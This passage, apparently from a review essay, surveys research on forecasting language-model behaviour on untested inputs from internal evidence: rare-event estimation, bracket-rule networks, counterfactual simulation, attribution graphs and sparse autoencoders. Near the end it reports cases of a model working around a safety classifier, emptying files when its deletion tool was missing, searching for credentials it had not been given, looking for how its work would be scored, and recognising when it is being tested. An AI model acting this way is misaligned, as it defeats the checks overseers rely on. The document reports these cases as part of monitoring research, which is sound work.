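The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would close. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence to the activity just before the logits. It splits each recorded vector into a part along a direction that makes the target more likely and a part containing the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial vectors from n recorded ones, so 65,536 would yield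 more than four billion.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The version of importance sampling that adjusts positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that tracks whole inputs worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, which is about all that ordinary sampling could achieve here.

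Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. For example, if a model computes the hash function SHA-256, finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate rare events. QLD assumes that its two parts are independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated. This assumption failed in the small trained language models they tested, whose activations contain extreme values that a simple correlation does not capture.

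They also object to the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before comparing them, and fitting the curve required the true probabilities, which someone who needed an estimate in practice would not have.

Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of seven thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁷. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they might be for a catastrophic failure, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

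Both studies are far from the situation that motivates them. Their input tokens are independent of one another, and the behavior they study is a single token chosen without randomness. A dangerous plan would take a long series of tokens, in response to text that someone wrote on purpose.

### When training creates the dependence

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of what an estimate could achieve. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

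Now suppose training has produced a single feature that triggers all three conditions at once. Each condition still has a probability of one in a million, so the estimate is still 10⁻¹⁸, but the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The calculation would look the same as before, and a developer who relied on it would expect no failures in a billion uses, when there would be about a thousand.

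An estimate that rests on a false assumption can look as precise as a good one, whereas a loose proof is recognizable by its poor bound. Training makes this a serious problem because it adjusts all the weights together toward the same goal, which links parts of the network that would be unrelated in a random one. Even when no malicious intent is involved, training is most likely to create the connections that matter most to the network's behavior.

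Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions are false. He replies that an assumption is false for a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. In the example, the advice would be that one feature triggers all three conditions. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. The estimator would follow the structured part explicitly and presume independence only for the random part.

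This reply plausibly describes what a good estimate needs, but the difficulty then becomes finding the structure. ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it, instead of searching for it in the finished weights. The reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If something were hidden this well in a network's weights, studying them after training would be hopeless.

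The advice also needs to be right. *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the estimator to check it, on the grounds that some facts about a network come from how training selected it and have no short proof. Wrong advice can therefore make the estimate wrong, whereas with a verifier it would only loosen the bound.

So far the reply is mostly a plan. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of structure that an estimator could use. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse as the weights stop being random.

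*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the center's executive director, gives the project about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. To show how far off those goals are, the essay points out that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves simple math problems, although anyone can measure the rate.

### What a convincing test would look like

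ARC's current standard is that an estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. This alone is too easy to meet, because the advice given to the estimator could contain the answer. *Competing with sampling* therefore splits the input into two parts. The advice must be written before anyone chooses the first part, and the estimator must then give the average output for that choice. Advice that describes the network should work for most choices, unlike a memorized answer, which works for only one.

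For trained networks, the natural test is to repeat Wu and Hilton's comparison on a larger scale, estimating the probabilities first and then measuring them with a far bigger sample. Parulekar and Liu's objection implies that nobody should adjust the estimates using the measured values. The test should also include the computation needed to find the advice, because ARC hopes that explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it. *Returning to ARC* gives a less than 50% chance that explanations are this easy to find.

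An estimator could score well on average and still miss the rare dependencies that cause the dangerous errors. A harder test would be to plant such a dependency in some networks, such as a feature that makes several safeguards fail at once, without telling the people who run the estimator. If the estimate rises in those networks and stays low in otherwise identical ones, the method has detected something that random tests would miss. The planted dependencies would have to vary, because an estimator that detects one familiar kind may miss the kinds that ordinary training produces.

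Researchers can check an estimate only when they have enough compute to measure the true probability. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to measure events as rare as one in a billion in very small models. Trusting an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for a large model would mean relying on the method's record with more common events and assuming that no further connection appears between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸.

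## Forecasting behavior outside the training distribution from internal evidence

Even without a proof or a trusted estimate, researchers can forecast what a network will do on a new kind of input and then run the network to check. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with hundreds of small networks they trained on data that fit two different rules.

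### Two rules that fit the same training data

The networks are 270 transformers that classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied either both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()`, so the training data gave no reason to prefer either rule.

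Li and colleagues tested which rule each network had learned using 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. A network's score is the share of these strings it rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule perfectly scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule perfectly scores 0%.

The networks had one, two or three layers and varied in their number of attention heads, random seeds and weight decay (a penalty during training that keeps weights small). All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest fell in between, differences that no test on familiar strings would have revealed. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training strings could move a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage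 points.

### Looking for heads that track violations

A network outputs its classification at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined where each attention head attends from that position. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. They say a head tracks violations if its attention separates them from the other brackets on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Familiar invalid strings also contain violations, so they could find these heads without the new strings.

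They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Intuitively, a network that only counts brackets doesn't need to locate the violations.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a violation-tracking head rejected more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had the head, so its absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. The 96% also overstates how much the head helps with prediction, because two-layer networks tend toward the nesting rule anyway.

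Another measure, AUC, doesn't depend on how common each rule is. Here it is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Li and colleagues calculated AUC for networks not used to fit the predictors, first for a random selection and then for networks whose combination of depth and weight decay was missing from the fitting data.

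| Evidence used for the forecast | AUC, random selection | AUC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, depth, width and weight decay alone predicted the rule better than the internal evidence did. For new settings, they were almost useless, while the internal evidence kept much of its predictive value. The statistics in the second row, which describe properties such as how concentrated a head's attention is without referring to brackets or nesting, did as well as the head that the researchers could interpret. The networks' internal activity could therefore be used to forecast the rule, but a human explanation of that activity didn't make the forecast more accurate.

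### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that convert English statements into yes-or-no questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and the models differ essentially only in their random seeds. A model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since these are the same word in every training example.

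The first auxiliary and the main auxiliary are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary to the front gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the 79 models, the researchers found a head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar examples. Of those 59 models, 76% favored the grammatical rule on the new sentences, and 85% of all the models that favored the rule had such a head.

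These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favored the grammatical rule. Forecasting that rule for every model would have been correct for about 53 models, compared with about 57 when forecasting it only for models with the head. The head is informative (AUC 0.76), but this result is much weaker than the one for brackets.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A natural explanation for the bracket result is that the violation-tracking heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all the brackets.

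Violation-tracking heads come in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other brackets. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise do the reverse. Among the networks with violation-tracking heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

After the ablation, networks whose heads detected violations in the new strings got worse at rejecting those strings, as expected if the heads help carry out the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads got better at it. Sign-matching heads indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, but they make it follow the rule less well. This may be because all the new strings end with equal counts, so a sign-matching head attends mostly to brackets that obey the rule and passes on little evidence of the violation. Ablating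 single heads and replacing each head's attention with its average both gave the same pattern.

However, this result depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the new strings, whereas the forecasts used their behavior on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower the score. The heads that work against the nesting rule are therefore not exactly the ones used in the forecasts.

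In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

Ablation also affected familiar and new strings very differently. Removing all the attention patterns from the bracket networks lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed their scores on new strings a great deal. Across networks, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. A head that can be ablated without any change on familiar strings may therefore still matter a great deal on others. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but are less reliable elsewhere.

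### A shortcut that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen of the networks accepted every new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, which fits neither rule. This shortcut would be only about 75% accurate on familiar strings, because it accepts all the valid ones but also half of the invalid ones. The 18 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so they must have been using something else there.

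All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they make up 60% of the 30 networks trained with those settings. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count. Many one-layer networks also seemed to use the shortcut on the new strings for part of training, even if they later switched to counting.

Li and colleagues propose that the shortcut is vestigial, a circuit that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to override on familiar strings but not on others. Weight decay would normally remove such a circuit because it no longer improves accuracy. The researchers based their proposal on the networks' behavior and training history, and did not trace the circuit itself.

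An accurate and complete description of how a network handles familiar strings could still lead to a wrong forecast for new strings if the circuit that matters on the new ones has no visible effect on the familiar ones.

### Checking whether an answer came from the usual mechanism

Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole network would follow. A user of a language model may only want to know whether a particular answer to an unusual prompt is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters.

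Huang and colleagues used five tasks: picking out the name that is not repeated in a sentence, deciding whether a price lies within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books. For each task, earlier work had proposed a simple causal model of how a language model gets the answer. They then searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry the causal model's variables, such as the country in the city task.

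Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for the city task:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer, for example "Japan", and the activity along the directions that carry the country.
2. Run the model on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, but replace the activity along those directions with the recorded activity.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan" to the familiar prompt.
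4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often the answer carries over, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

If the transplanted activity reproduces the answer in many contexts, the answer probably came through the mechanism that works on familiar prompts. Otherwise, something else in the new prompt influenced the answer. The check may miss some errors, such as when a model retrieves the wrong country but outputs it as usual, because the transplanted activity would carry the wrong country too.

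Another method, value probing, needs less computation but was less accurate overall. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions and treats an uncertain reading as a warning.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and with ordinary probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on internal activity, in this case to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer but made the model less accurate. The table gives the AUC (0.5 again means guessing) for one change per task. The confidence column shows the best of several versions, and the probe uses activity at the last token of the prompt.

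| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| City's country, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

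Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes they tried, and its average AUC was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation hardly appears on familiar prompts. On the price task, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the simulation 0.91 before the currency was changed. After the change, the probe's AUC fell to 0.63, while the simulation's fell only to 0.86. Rewording the name task lowered the probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tested both methods only on familiar prompts could easily have picked the probe.

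The same pattern appears gradually in an experiment with the city task. The prompt began with two example cities from a single country and then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did, with an AUC of 0.93 for both. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.74, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

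Unlike confidence scores, the method requires many extra runs of the model for each answer and a causal model of the task. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from law to abstract algebra, and the only known mechanism common to them is the one for choosing an option. On the familiar questions among them, the simulation did slightly worse than confidence scores.

It also has to run the model on the new prompt before it can assess the answer. So it can flag a bad answer that someone would otherwise have trusted, but it can't predict which prompts will produce bad answers.

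### An input designed to mislead a counting mechanism

A known mechanism can also suggest where to look for failures. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, determines when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens of different lengths, not an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters are on the current line.

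In one of their prompts, the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would need nine more with its space. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues found three stages in this calculation:

1. Attention heads in the first layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break into an estimate of the character count.
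2. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. Later parts of the model compare the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write.

They checked the first stage by replacing the activity that represents the count with the average activity for a different count. The model then changed its decision about the line break accordingly.

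The counting heads count from the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on other kinds of text and noticed that they sometimes attend to the symbol @@ instead. Programmers' tools use @@ to mark the start of a changed section in a file, where a count might sensibly begin. The researchers predicted that @@ would throw off the count in ordinary prose.

Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line stopped the model from giving a line break as its top prediction. The counting heads split their attention between the previous line break and the symbol, as expected. The symbol had a similar effect when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

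Any strange insertion might have confused the model, so a control experiment tested 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of these also looked like code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more.

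This is good evidence that the mechanism explains the failure, which testing the model on ordinary prose would probably not reveal. But the researchers had to see the heads respond to @@ in real text before they could predict its effect elsewhere, because the mechanism alone did not identify it. The result also covers only one weakness in one task, and doesn't show how many other weaknesses the mechanism has.

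### A competition to predict fragile answers

In these studies, the people who made the forecasts also chose the tests. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a competition with hidden test cases. Entrants receive an olympiad-level math problem and a language model that solves it. Their program must predict whether the model would still succeed if someone rewrote the problem, and it may use the model's weights, internal activity and output probabilities. In the organizers' early trials, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

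The organizers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, and its website lists a workshop on December 11. The outcomes reported so far are preliminary. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, described their entry in November, before the final test on private problems.

Ishraq and colleagues' program reads the model's internal activity as it processes a problem and estimates how long a reference model would need to reason about it. The program then predicts that answers to harder problems are fragile. It was right in 10 of 14 cases on one hidden validation set and 14 of 21 on the other. Always making the same prediction for a given model would have been right in 9 and 12 cases, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that a difference of one or two cases is weak evidence.

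The program did better on 34 published cases, getting 28 right, compared with 18 for constant answers and 24 for a method that used only the problem's length. But the researchers had already used those cases to decide that harder problems should count as fragile.

The entry may also reveal little about how a particular model reasons. Whenever the organizers had labeled two of the four small models on the same problem, the labels matched, so they may reflect the problem more than the model. When Ishraq and colleagues pushed one model's activity along the direction their probe reads, the model's reasoning didn't get longer or shorter, although they tried only one layer and one strength.

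The most serious failure came on a second set of math problems, where the probe's AUC was 0.35, compared with 0.88 on the competition problems. In the second set, then, the easier problems had the more fragile answers. Ishraq and colleagues attribute most of this reversal to the rewrites. On the competition problems, the rewrite that decided a label most often added a contradictory premise, so the correct reply was that there was no solution. A different kind of rewrite decided most labels in the second set.

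Several other predictors in their report looked good at first but did poorly on new cases. One had an AUC of 0.87 on the published cases but got only 4 of the 14 hidden ones right. They also reanalyzed the organizers' probe and found that its 58% accuracy came partly from choosing the best layer after seeing the results. With a fair choice of layer, it was right about 55% of the time.

### Causal mechanisms or reliable signs

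Huang and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that causal mechanisms carry over to new inputs. They argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behavior. A feature that merely correlates with correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change.

Li and colleagues defend a different aim, which they call instrumentalist. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict what people will observe, while realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks. On the instrumentalist view, an attention pattern is worth knowing about if it predicts behavior, whether or not it causes that behavior. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers without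 editing any genes. They add that gene editing can mislead because it may disturb other processes in the cell, and that ablating part of a network may mislead in a similar way.

The experiments with brackets and questions count against the strict causal view. Removing some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule made a network follow the rule more closely, and removing the heads that predicted the grammatical rule had no measurable effect. Backup circuits may have hidden the effect of the ablation in the question-formation models, but they don't explain the bracket result.

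A feature can also causally affect a model's behavior without being a good basis for forecasting it. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. They suggest that the model computes these features easily on every prompt, including those it answers incorrectly.

Instrumentalists have difficulty knowing in advance which signs will remain reliable. Huang and colleagues' ordinary probes were excellent signs on familiar prompts but sometimes worthless on new ones. Training settings predicted the bracket rule with an AUC of 0.95, but that performance did not hold for new settings. Ishraq and colleagues' measure of difficulty changed direction between two sets of problems. In each case, the only reason to trust the sign was that it had worked well before, under conditions that no longer held. Understanding why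 a sign works would at least show which changes are likely to make it fail.

Comparisons between networks also give some support to the causal side. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by their predicted accuracy on an unfamiliar style of picture, such as sketches instead of photographs. For each class of object, they extracted the circuits that a network uses in different styles. A network scores high if its circuit for a class stays similar across styles and differs from its circuits for other classes.

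The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' actual accuracy. The best of three standard measures, which compare patterns of activity instead of circuits, reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking approaches the true one as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that a more accurate network always has a higher score. They support that assumption with the same kind of correlation, so the proof adds little to the correlational evidence. Although they derived the score from a theory about mechanisms, it is still an indicator of accuracy that they tested on a collection of networks.

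*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that language models tend to do well on arithmetic problems in a new format if they use the same circuit as in a familiar one. But a simple measure of the model's uncertainty when it answers predicts correctness at least as well. The researchers have no theory of when shared circuits should predict success, so shared circuits are, for now, just another correlate of it.

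A causal account is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast, but it matters more when there is little past performance to go on. Li and colleagues could check their sign on hundreds of networks because the networks were small enough to run easily on the new strings. Gurnee and colleagues had only one model and relied on knowing what its counting heads were for. Developers of large language models are usually in the same position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be hard to apply to these models because few comparable ones exist and a single attention head matters less in a larger network.

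## What mechanistic evidence covers in frontier language models

Some of the researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines had earlier worked on a wider study of the same model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The study examined the model's internal mechanisms as the model answered questions, planned rhymes, refused harmful requests and made things up. Anthropic has since released much more capable models, but the study gives an estimate of how often researchers can explain what a commercial language model does.

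### Tracing one prompt at a time

Because the neurons in an MLP layer are so entangled, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the neurons in the model's MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Only a few features are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports an average of 235 per token.

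The method then works on a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity, including where each attention head attends.
2. Use the features to reconstruct the output of each MLP layer.
3. Wherever the reconstruction differs from the original, add an error node, a list of numbers that makes up the difference and has no interpretation.
4. Hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
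5. Remove the parts that contribute least, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor Austin. The researchers checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

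Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This informal estimate doesn't measure how much of the model's everyday use the method could explain. They write that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since built versions of the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but these are far smaller than frontier models.

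### What the graphs leave out

The error nodes contain whatever the features miss. In Haiku, the features missed roughly a fifth of the MLP layers' output (a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%). Simplifying a graph so that people can read it loses more information. Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes.

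The graphs also don't explain attention, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention.

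A feature's absence from a graph is hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes are sometimes active before the second line begins, which suggests that the model plans the line's ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

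Finally, a graph can give the right answer by the wrong steps. The error nodes force its output to match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the substitute and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an online research post, describes one way the steps can be wrong. In a small artificial model with a known mechanism, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty that keeps few features active favored these shortcuts because they need fewer features.

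### An exact match on one prompt

The argument from mechanism to untested inputs assumes that the network's logits are within e of an algorithm's on every input in the domain. An attribution graph satisfies this premise if the domain is a single prompt, because its error nodes make e zero. But the error nodes and attention patterns come from running the original model on that prompt. Getting them for a new prompt requires running the model on it, which already gives the model's answer.

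Without error nodes, the substitute can run on any prompt, but e is often too large. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Where the choices differ, e must be at least half of the substitute's margin, so the argument fails. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the two models probably agree more often on easier text. But any measured rate of agreement comes from a finite sample. A proof would need a limit on e calculated from the weights, and such limits are useless at this scale because worst-case errors compound from layer to layer.

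Attribution graphs can still suggest where a model will fail. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku treats questions as unanswerable by default, and that features for well-known people and things switch this default off. In one case, the model seems to have made up a paper by a real author because the author's name was familiar enough to switch it off. If this mechanism is general, Haiku should invent answers most often about people whose names are familiar but whose work it hasn't learned. Testers could check this prediction on new names, but like the forecast about the @@ symbol, it sets no limit on failures elsewhere.

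### Features that work on one dataset

A developer can monitor individual features without tracing a whole computation. A feature that was active whenever a model was about to deceive someone would help detect deception on untested inputs, provided it meant the same thing there. Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but usually covers only one layer.

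Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a feature keeps its meaning from one dataset to another. They looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 model that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information available. They chose the features using 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable. On further questions from the same dataset, the best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe trained on all of a layer's activity.

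They then tried the same features and probe on four other datasets: similar questions about passages, yes-or-no questions, equations that sometimes included an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous. Several features did well on the equations, and a few matched the probe on the similar passages, but they did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on the questions about people's ages.

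One of the layers contained good features for three of the new datasets, but they were not the ones selected using the original questions, and someone with only those questions would not have known to choose them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did no better on the others than the best single feature. Heindrich and colleagues tested only one family of models and used simple search methods, so a better search might find features that transfer.

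The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), describes a study of features for refusing harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly had no good feature for this, while those trained on chats did. Even with identical data, the features vary with the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were the same.

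Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a circuit component responsible for a behavior on some inputs may have a negligible effect on others. Small changes to the threshold for including a component can also change which circuit a researcher finds.

### A proof needs a theorem

Suppose someone solved all these problems and could calculate tight bounds for a frontier model. They would still have to say what the bounds are about. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, this is easy:

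argmaxⱼ M(t)ⱼ = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) for every input t

The left side is the output with the highest logit, and the right side is the correct answer. A computer can calculate everything in the formula from the input and the weights.

Nobody can yet write such a formula for "does not deceive the user". Defining it as "never outputs a false statement" would count honest mistakes as deception and allow a misleading selection of true facts. A better definition would have to mention what the model believes and what it is trying to make the user believe, and researchers have no agreed way to define either in terms of weights and activity. Whether a statement such as "I sent the email" is true also depends on what happened outside the network. Sharkey and colleagues point out that proofs about AI agents would need a formal model of their surroundings, which may be impossible to write. Without a definition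 of the correct answer, nobody can establish the argument's second premise, that the algorithm always gives it.

The usual reply is that narrower properties are easier to specify. Sharkey and colleagues expect weaker claims about specific behaviors to become feasible sooner than a general guarantee. For example, if researchers could identify all of a model's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one. Rough descriptions of the components might be enough, but the list would have to be complete, and current feature dictionaries are incomplete.

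A specification can also cover the output alone. "Never prints this password" and "never calls the tool that deletes files" are as precise as the formula above, but a model can satisfy a precise rule and still defeat its purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, describes a training task in which the model was supposed to delete some files but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead. A proof that the model never calls the deletion tool would have held in this episode without protecting the files' contents. In another case, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the script.

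A developer could also count an output as dangerous if a second model flags it, as Gross suggested for proofs about language models. This would make the theorem precise without a separate definition of danger, but the theorem would be only as good as the second model's accuracy on outputs that nobody has seen.

### How developers have used internal evidence

Developers use internal evidence to assess models, mostly to investigate behavior that has already occurred. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and selected features related to deception, unsafe behavior and similar concerns. During training, an automated system flagged transcripts on which these features were unusually active. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its work would be scored. A method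 like this can find problems that a reader of the transcripts would miss, but only after the model has run on the input.

Anthropic also found that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one episode, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. The feature may have made the risk more noticeable to the model. Someone who knew only the label would probably have predicted the opposite effect. Similarly, the violation-tracking heads in the bracket networks sometimes worked against the rule they predicted.

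Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, bears most directly on untested situations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, good test results may not carry over to real use. The model's text may not show that it recognizes a test, so Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how to train one. A second model reconstructs the original activity from the description, and both models learn to make the reconstruction accurate. This training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, and Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may make up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6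 and checked their findings with other methods.

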